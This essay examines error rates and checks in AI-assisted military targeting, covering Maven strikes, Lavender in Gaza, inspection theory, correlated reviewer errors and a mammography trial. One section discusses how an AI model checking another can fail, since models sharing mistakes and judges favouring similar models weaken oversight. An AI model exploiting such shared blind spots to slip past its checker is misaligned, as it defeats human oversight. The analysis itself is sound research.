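In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm workers were driving home about 300 metres away. Shabibi reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

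The software correctly detected a vehicle. If the men were farm workers, as Barakat says, the mistake was identifying them as a threat, and the public account doesn't show what led the commander to that conclusion. Without the detection, nobody would have had to decide what the vehicle was. A detector that finds more objects also finds more harmless ones, and during a raid there may be only seconds to distinguish them from threats.

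The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. If its records list the three men as enemies, the strike would count as a success in an error rate calculated from those records, but as a false alarm in one based on Barakat's account.

Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Other strikes from those years may have involved the software without anyone outside the military knowing. The number of US strikes it supported in Iraq and Syria is classified.

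### Civilian deaths in Somalia

The US military also brought Maven to Somalia in December 2017, to an air base used by its special forces. The models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. According to Manson, the official in charge of integrating the software called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan.

Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars published jointly with The Intercept, finds that civilian harm from US attacks in Somalia increased after Maven's arrival. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

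That conclusion is sound, but the rise in deaths is not evidence that Maven caused them. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, Trump had declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This relaxed the rules meant to protect civilians and gave commanders more freedom to strike. For example, if looser rules tripled the number of strikes while Maven halved the deaths per strike, total deaths would still rise by 50 percent.

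Deaths per strike would be a better measure, but it could also change because commanders chose different kinds of targets or accepted more risk to civilians. A convincing study would compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Only the military knows which strikes used Maven.

Airwars gathers its casualty data largely from local reports, news media and official statements, and witnesses in areas held by armed groups are hard to reach. Some deaths may go unreported, and people may disagree about whether a dead man was a fighter. If reporting improved over the same period, recorded deaths could rise even if actual deaths did not.

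### Lavender in Gaza

An alleged error rate is public for Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of the system in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely almost everyone in Gaza was to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

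According to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that about 90 percent were linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, because the armed groups have no women.

The Israeli military denied this, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would comply with international law and its own rules.

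These positions are partly compatible, since a database that combines intelligence on individuals could also rank them. The main disagreement is over whether analysts really examined each person. Records of how long analysts spent on each person and what they opened could help to settle this.

The alleged 10 percent is the share of marked people who were not militants, so it corresponds to a precision of 90 percent, not a false alarm rate of 10 percent. If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10 percent were mistakes, it wrongly marked 3,700 people. If it had rated 2 million people, nearly all of them civilians, its false alarm rate would have been about 0.2 percent.

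The 10 percent figure is uncertain. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the true share could plausibly be between 7 and 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people. The staff also judged each case from intelligence that may have included the data Lavender had used, so they could have made some of the same mistakes as the software.

The officers also said that the threshold for marking someone changed during the war, and that a looser definition of a militant included police and civil defence workers. An error rate measured at one threshold doesn't apply at a lower one, because lowering the threshold adds the people for whom the evidence is weakest.

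Checking that the target was male would catch only the cases in which Lavender had marked a woman. A civilian man who shared a militant's name, or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant, would pass. According to the officers, a person approved every name, but nobody checked for the most likely mistakes.

### Why outsiders cannot calculate a false alarm rate

Neither the number of civilian sites that Maven's software examined nor the number it wrongly recommended as targets is public. The number of strikes cannot replace these figures, because it excludes everything the software examined but did not recommend and every recommendation that people rejected.

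Suppose that a force strikes 1,000 sites and that 10 of them turn out to be civilian. The software's false alarm rate could be any of these:

| | People rejected no wrong recommendations | People rejected 90 wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Software examined 2,000 civilian sites | 0.5% | 5% |
| Software examined 200,000 civilian sites | 0.005% | 0.05% |

The same 1,000 strikes are compatible with rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. People caught none of the wrong recommendations in the left-hand column and nine out of ten in the right-hand column.

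The share of strikes that hit the wrong target is unknown. The school in Minab is one known mistake among more than 1,000 targets struck that day, but nobody has published an assessment of the rest. Investigators and journalists looked closely at Minab because so many children died. If the missiles had hit the school at night, when it was empty, the targeting error would have been the same, but few people outside Iran might have heard of it. A strike on a correctly identified military target can also kill civilians nearby. Death tolls measure harm, which matters more than accuracy, but they are a poor guide to how often software or people misidentify targets.

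Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of a strike afterwards. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies the existing process could make the same errors faster. The military would need these records to measure how often that happens:

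| Record | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Every site the software examined, with its label | Counting the civilian sites that could have raised a false alarm |
| Every recommendation, and whether people accepted it | Separating the software's errors from those that people let through |
| The date of the evidence behind each label | Finding out how many errors came from old information |
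| What each recommended site really was, as judged by people not involved in the strike | Calculating precision and the number of false alarms |
| What a random sample of the other sites really were | Estimating how many military sites the software missed |
| Whether staff used the software for each strike | Comparing strikes with and without it |

The military probably holds some of these records already, because software usually logs what its users do. It is harder to establish what each site really was. A strike may leave only rubble, and the intelligence that justified the attack can't be used as proof of its own accuracy.

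Reviewers could check a random sample instead of every strike. US and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month. If independent reviewers had picked 300 of them at random and found that all 300 were military, they could have been 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the targets were not. A government could keep the locations secret and publish only the totals.

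## Where an intermediate check lowers the risk of the whole chain

Reviewing a random sample of past strikes can show how often a chain goes wrong, but only after the damage. A check between stages can stop an error before anyone acts on it. The benefit of adding one is:

benefit = W × c × a × h − cost of delay − cost of wrongly stopped items

W is the number of wrong items that reach the check, and c is the chance that it catches an error the earlier stages missed. The chance that somebody acts on its objection is a, and h is the harm avoided each time. If 100 wrong items reach the check, the results could be:

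| Type of check | Errors caught | Objections acted on | Wrong items left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the chain | 90% | All | 10 |
| Relies on the chain's own data | 20% | All | 80 |
| Independent of the chain | 90% | Half | 55 |

An independent check that people heed half the time is still better than one they always heed but that repeats the chain's mistakes. But because the factors that determine a check's value multiply, a check is useless if any one of them is zero. The analyst who noticed the school in Minab caught the error, but the note never reached anyone who could act on it. Putting Patriot launchers on standby added a step without a new look at the track, so it had almost no chance of catching an error.

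An intermediate check can do more harm than good, because it delays engagements and stops some that are right. Suppose a check examines 1,000 proposed engagements, 100 against friendly aircraft and 900 against real attackers. If it stops 90 percent of the wrong engagements and 2 percent of the right ones, it saves 90 friendly aircraft and lets 18 attackers through. The check is clearly worthwhile in this case if both mistakes do equal harm and the delay does none.

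If better tracking cuts wrong engagements to 10 in 1,000, the same check saves 9 friends but lets about 20 attackers through. It then does more harm than good, assuming that losing a friend and missing an attacker are equally harmful. The break-even point is about 22 wrong engagements in 1,000, and it rises to 100 if a missed attacker does five times as much harm as a lost friend. Designers therefore need to reconsider a check whenever the rest of the chain changes.

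### Lessons from production lines

Factories face a similar problem. A part passes through several machines, any of which can spoil it, and managers have to decide where to place inspectors. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to study how to run such systems, have worked on this since at least 1964, when Lindsay and Bishop showed in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* that the cheapest plan is to inspect either every item or none at each possible inspection point. White's 1966 paper, *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, reached a similar result for lines that replace defective items with good ones.

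Each inspection has the same expected value, so it is best to inspect either every item or none. If an inspection costs $1, 5 percent of items are defective and catching a defect saves $30, each inspection saves $1.50 on average, and inspecting every item is worthwhile. If only 2 percent are defective, each inspection saves 60 cents on average, and none is worthwhile. If the average saving equaled the cost, inspecting any share of the items would be equally good.

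This reasoning assumes that nothing distinguishes the items before they are checked. If some tracks are known to be riskier, for instance because they have just passed close to another aircraft, the same rule can justify checking all of those and none of the rest.

Where to inspect depends on how much is lost when a defect is found late. Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006) explain in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* that inspecting only finished products keeps inspection cheap, but scrapping a finished product wastes all the work that went into it. In a targeting chain, the wasted work is only a little computing time. The stronger reason to check early is that a fault may become undetectable. Trippi (1968) points out in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* that a fault in a factory product may be easy to test for until the outer casing goes on,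 and impossible afterwards. A label such as "hostile" can have the same effect, because it hides the evidence behind it from later stages.

Several assumptions in the factory models fail in such a chain, most obviously the assumption that inspectors make no mistakes. Lindsay and Bishop assumed this, as did 32 of the 58 papers that Mandroli and colleagues classified. Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (2018).

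Inspectors' mistakes can change the best inspection plan. In *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974), Eppen and Hurst found that the best plan with imperfect inspectors usually, but not always, still has one range of conditions in which to inspect and another in which not to. In *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (1982), Ballou and Pazer found that inspectors' average error rates could significantly change the best number and positions of inspection stations. Variation in the inspectors' performance made little difference.

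Trippi's model also assumes that each stage creates defects independently of the others, which rules out propagated errors. Most models describe a single line of machines, whereas sensor fusion merges several lines. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues note that tracing a defect to its origin is mathematically difficult after lines have merged. The models also commonly assume that customers judge quality perfectly, but a military may never learn what it hit.

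Factories and missile crews also differ in how much time they have for checks. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, found that most models convert inspection time into money. Only one of the optimisation papers they reviewed treated it as a limit. Converting time into money works for a factory, which can pay for a slow inspection, but not for a missile crew, which has no way to get more time.

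Simple rules for placing inspections are also unreliable. Peters and Williams (1984), in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, tested five rules of thumb. For several of them, the condition that was supposed to make the rule work was unrelated to how well it performed. The factory research is therefore more useful for calculating the value of each check than for deciding where checks belong in air defence. However, Trippi found that small errors in placing inspections had fairly little effect on total cost.

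### Four places for a check

A check could come at any of these points:

| Where | Errors it can catch | Outside evidence it could use |
|---|---|---|
| On source data | Misaligned sensors, broken IFF equipment, outdated records | A known airliner's position, a transponder test, a recent image |
| After track correlation | Swapped or duplicate tracks, reused track numbers | Another type of sensor, a visual sighting |
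| After identification | Wrong types and identities, including those caused by earlier errors | Flight schedules, air traffic control |
| Before action | In principle, any earlier error, including a poor choice of target or weapon | Any of the above, if there is time |

A check later in the chain can catch errors from more stages. Suppose that of 100 wrong recommendations, 30 begin in the source data, 30 in track correlation and 40 in identification. A check on source data that catches 90 percent of the errors that begin there removes 27 of the 100. A check before action could remove as many by catching only 27 percent of all the errors.

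The later check also has fewer items to examine. In the earlier air picture of 10,000 tracks, the first stage raised about 105 alarms. At ten seconds each, a person would need 28 hours to examine all the tracks but less than 18 minutes for the alarms. But the alarms don't include the attackers that the first stage missed.

Checking source data is a good way to find faults that affect many items at once. A single comparison with air traffic control could have exposed the misaligned launcher that shot down Flight 752. Crews can often make such comparisons before a battle, when a few minutes' delay does almost no harm. The results have to reach the people who later decide whether to fire, which didn't happen with the IFF failures on the Gettysburg.

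A check for swapped tracks works best soon after two aircraft have passed close to each other, while the software can still identify which tracks to recheck. After identification, a reviewer can compare the label with the track and with information from outside the chain. Roux and van Vuuren's air picture manager works at this stage.

The check before action is the only one of the four that can catch mistakes in ranking threats or choosing weapons, but it is also the most likely to run out of time.

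A check can catch an error without fixing its cause. Mandroli and colleagues distinguish inspection, which removes defective products, from diagnosis, which finds why the production line keeps making them. If a reviewer removes a school from one target list but leaves the database unchanged, W will be just as large next time.

### Mistakes that separate reviewers share

The table of 100 wrong items is based on an independent check, but putting two reviewers in separate rooms doesn't make their errors independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each answer.

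For every input, their model has a number θ, the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. If p is the average of θ over all inputs, the probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is:

probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ

If the perception system and the check each fail with probability p, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input with probability p². The actual probability is higher by the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is seldom plausible. Some inputs are difficult for nearly every system, and developing the systems separately doesn't change that.

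The same argument applies to people reviewing tracks. Suppose a fifth of tracks are hard, and each reviewer has a 50 percent chance of misjudging a hard track, independent of the other reviewers, and never misjudges the rest. Each reviewer is wrong about 10 percent of tracks. If those errors were spread evenly over all tracks, two reviewers would both be wrong about 1 percent, but because the errors all fall on hard tracks, they are both wrong about 5 percent. The second reviewer catches only half of the first one's errors, instead of 90 percent.

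Adding a third reviewer and taking a majority vote wouldn't help. On a hard track, the majority would be wrong half the time, so the overall error rate would still be 10 percent. Voting can also raise the error rate. If a tenth of tracks were hard and each reviewer misjudged 80 percent of those, one reviewer would misjudge 8 percent of all tracks, and a majority of three would misjudge about 9 percent.

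Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such shared errors occur in practice. They had 27 students at two universities separately write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

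Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99 percent of inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1 percent of inputs, independent errors would have had less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of making eight programs fail on the same input in a million tests. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

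The experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence, but it doesn't show how often a vote would have launched an interceptor by mistake. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, and 240 of them were intermediate results, so two programs could fail on the same input without making the same launch decision. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argued that some of the critics had misdescribed it. The test was too favourable to voting in one respect, because all the students worked from a specification that earlier use had largely cleared of mistakes. A faulty specification could mislead every version at once.

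Using different methods reduces shared errors. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed in different ways, and finds that these programs are less likely to fail together. Suppose one reviewer in the example judges a track by its radar signature and the other by the flight schedule. If the fifth of tracks that is hard for one doesn't overlap with the fifth that is hard for the other, they will never both be wrong about the same track.

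Proving that two checks are independent is difficult. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence when failures must be extremely rare, because testers would have to wait too long for joint failures. A designer can more easily find out whether two checks share a sensor, database or training data.

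A system that compares two checks needs a set response for when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results. They also describe the Airbus A310, in which a disagreement disconnected the automatic flap control and the crew used backup procedures. Air defence has no comparable safe default, because holding fire is dangerous if the object is a missile.

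### Using one AI model to check another

AI has greatly reduced the time and money needed to get a second opinion. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, because language models have made each version cheaper to write. A model can also review another model's classification or recommendation in seconds, but the review is less useful the more mistakes the two models share.

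Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two accurate models will agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracies. In simplified form:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

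Suppose two models each label 90 percent of aircraft correctly as friend or enemy. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82 percent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.5. They disagree on the other 9 percent, and the second model is right in half of those cases. It therefore catches 45 percent of the first model's errors, while someone who knew only its accuracy would expect it to catch 90 percent.

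Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had four options, so models picking at random among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

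Better models also make fewer mistakes, so they are not necessarily worse checkers overall, but the gain can be smaller than their accuracy suggests. Two models that are each 95 percent accurate and share 80 percent of their errors are both wrong 4 percent of the time, the same rate as two models that are each 80 percent accurate and err independently. Both studies used models that are now old and relied largely on multiple-choice questions, so their figures may not apply to current models or to radar tracks.

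Giving the checker different evidence may matter more than choosing a different model. A weaker model with access to flight schedules or business listings could catch errors that a stronger one without them would miss.

Where the chain is checked also matters. In Mishra's tests, checking every stage reduced the spread of errors by 82.1 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for checking only the final answer. Each stage's check added about 215 milliseconds, or roughly a second across five stages. The gap might be smaller in ordinary use, because Mishra developed the system and part of the test material was designed to trip up the agents.

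A checker also needs someone or something to act on its findings. In Rahman's chain, the last stage repaired none of the damage the audits flagged, so *a* was zero. Some audits also gave false assurance about evidence they had flagged as damaged, so a later stage that read only the assurance would have had no reason to stop.

### A screening trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence on dividing checks between people and AI comes from medicine. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest usually went to one. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

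Hernström and colleagues reported the detections and workload in 2025. Gommers and colleagues followed in January 2026 with the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Together, the results were:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
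| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported procedure found more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms, and the radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. Removing the second reader from most mammograms therefore didn't make the whole process worse. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of error rates on old images, because the researchers randomly assigned women to the two procedures and followed them afterwards.

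The benefit of the extra detections to the women is less clear. Screening can find cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and these also raise the detection rate. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better sign of harmful misses. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise.

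The trial also can't separate the effect of allocating readers by risk from the effect of showing them the AI's score and marks. The radiologists saw this output while forming their own opinions, so their judgments weren't independent of the software. The result supports the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show that one reader is generally as good as two.

Some of this could transfer to military chains. True cases were rare in the trial, at fewer than one woman in 100, as real targets are in military chains. When staff prepare a target list weeks ahead, software could send the doubtful sites to two reviewers and the others to one. The risk score would have to measure the chance that a site's label was wrong, because a score for the target's value could send reviewers to the wrong sites.

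Air defence with seconds to decide differs from cancer screening. A radiologist who suspects cancer can recall the woman for more tests, and a false alarm usually leads to worry and an extra appointment. A missile crew may have no time for another test, and a false alarm can kill everyone on an aircraft. The crew may also never get reliable feedback on the aircraft it let pass, whereas the researchers eventually learned about most of the missed cancers. An attacker, unlike a cancer, could learn which tracks get less scrutiny and try to imitate them.

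### The case against adding checks

Any check that can stop a wrong engagement can also stop a right one. Ralston shows this tradeoff as a curve that runs from never declaring an aircraft hostile, which shoots no friends but stops no attackers, to declaring every aircraft hostile. The best rules for a given set of sensors lie on this curve, so moving from one to another can save friends only by letting more attackers through.

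A reviewer who applies a stricter standard to the same sensor data can therefore, at best, choose another point on this curve. That may be worthwhile if the old rule classified aircraft as hostile too readily. But sparing more friendly aircraft without missing more attackers requires new evidence, or better use of the existing evidence if the old rule was not on the curve.

A check can also add risk by delaying fire. Suppose a battery has time for two shots at each incoming missile, and each shot hits 80 percent of the time. Of 100 missiles, 4 get through. If the check takes up the time for the second shot, 20 get through, even if it approves every engagement correctly. The check is then worthwhile only if the crew expects it to prevent a comparable amount of harm to friendly aircraft. The delay is the best argument for automatic fire against ballistic missiles, but a much weaker one for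 automatic fire against a slow aircraft that is still far away.

A poor check can also make people more confident in a mistake, as happened on the Vincennes when a search of the schedule failed to find Flight 655. A check that returns only "found" or "not found" may need a third result for searches too rushed to be reliable.

Reviewers may also relax if they know that others are checking. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 70 percent of errors. Two who work just as hard and miss errors independently would catch 91 percent between them. If each relaxes and catches only 45 percent, together they catch about 70 percent, no more than the one reviewer did. If they relax further, or tend to miss the same errors, the pair would do worse than one reviewer working alone.

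Reviewers can assume that another person or system has already checked for an error. The captain of the Sides deferred to the Vincennes, and some Central Command staff reportedly counted on Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though two cases can't show how often this happens. Giving each reviewer a particular error to look for would make that assumption harder. One reviewer could compare the track with data from another sensor while another looked for civilian activity at the site.

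A good first check also makes the second harder, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The second check can still help, but the few errors it catches have to justify the time spent reviewing everything else.

Commanders could measure some of these effects by inserting known errors into exercises, such as a friendly aircraft labeled hostile. They could count how many errors each reviewer caught, how often somebody acted on the objection, and how long it took. The exercises should also include hostile aircraft that are labeled correctly, so that a reviewer who objects to everything doesn't get a perfect score. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if reviewers know they are being tested.
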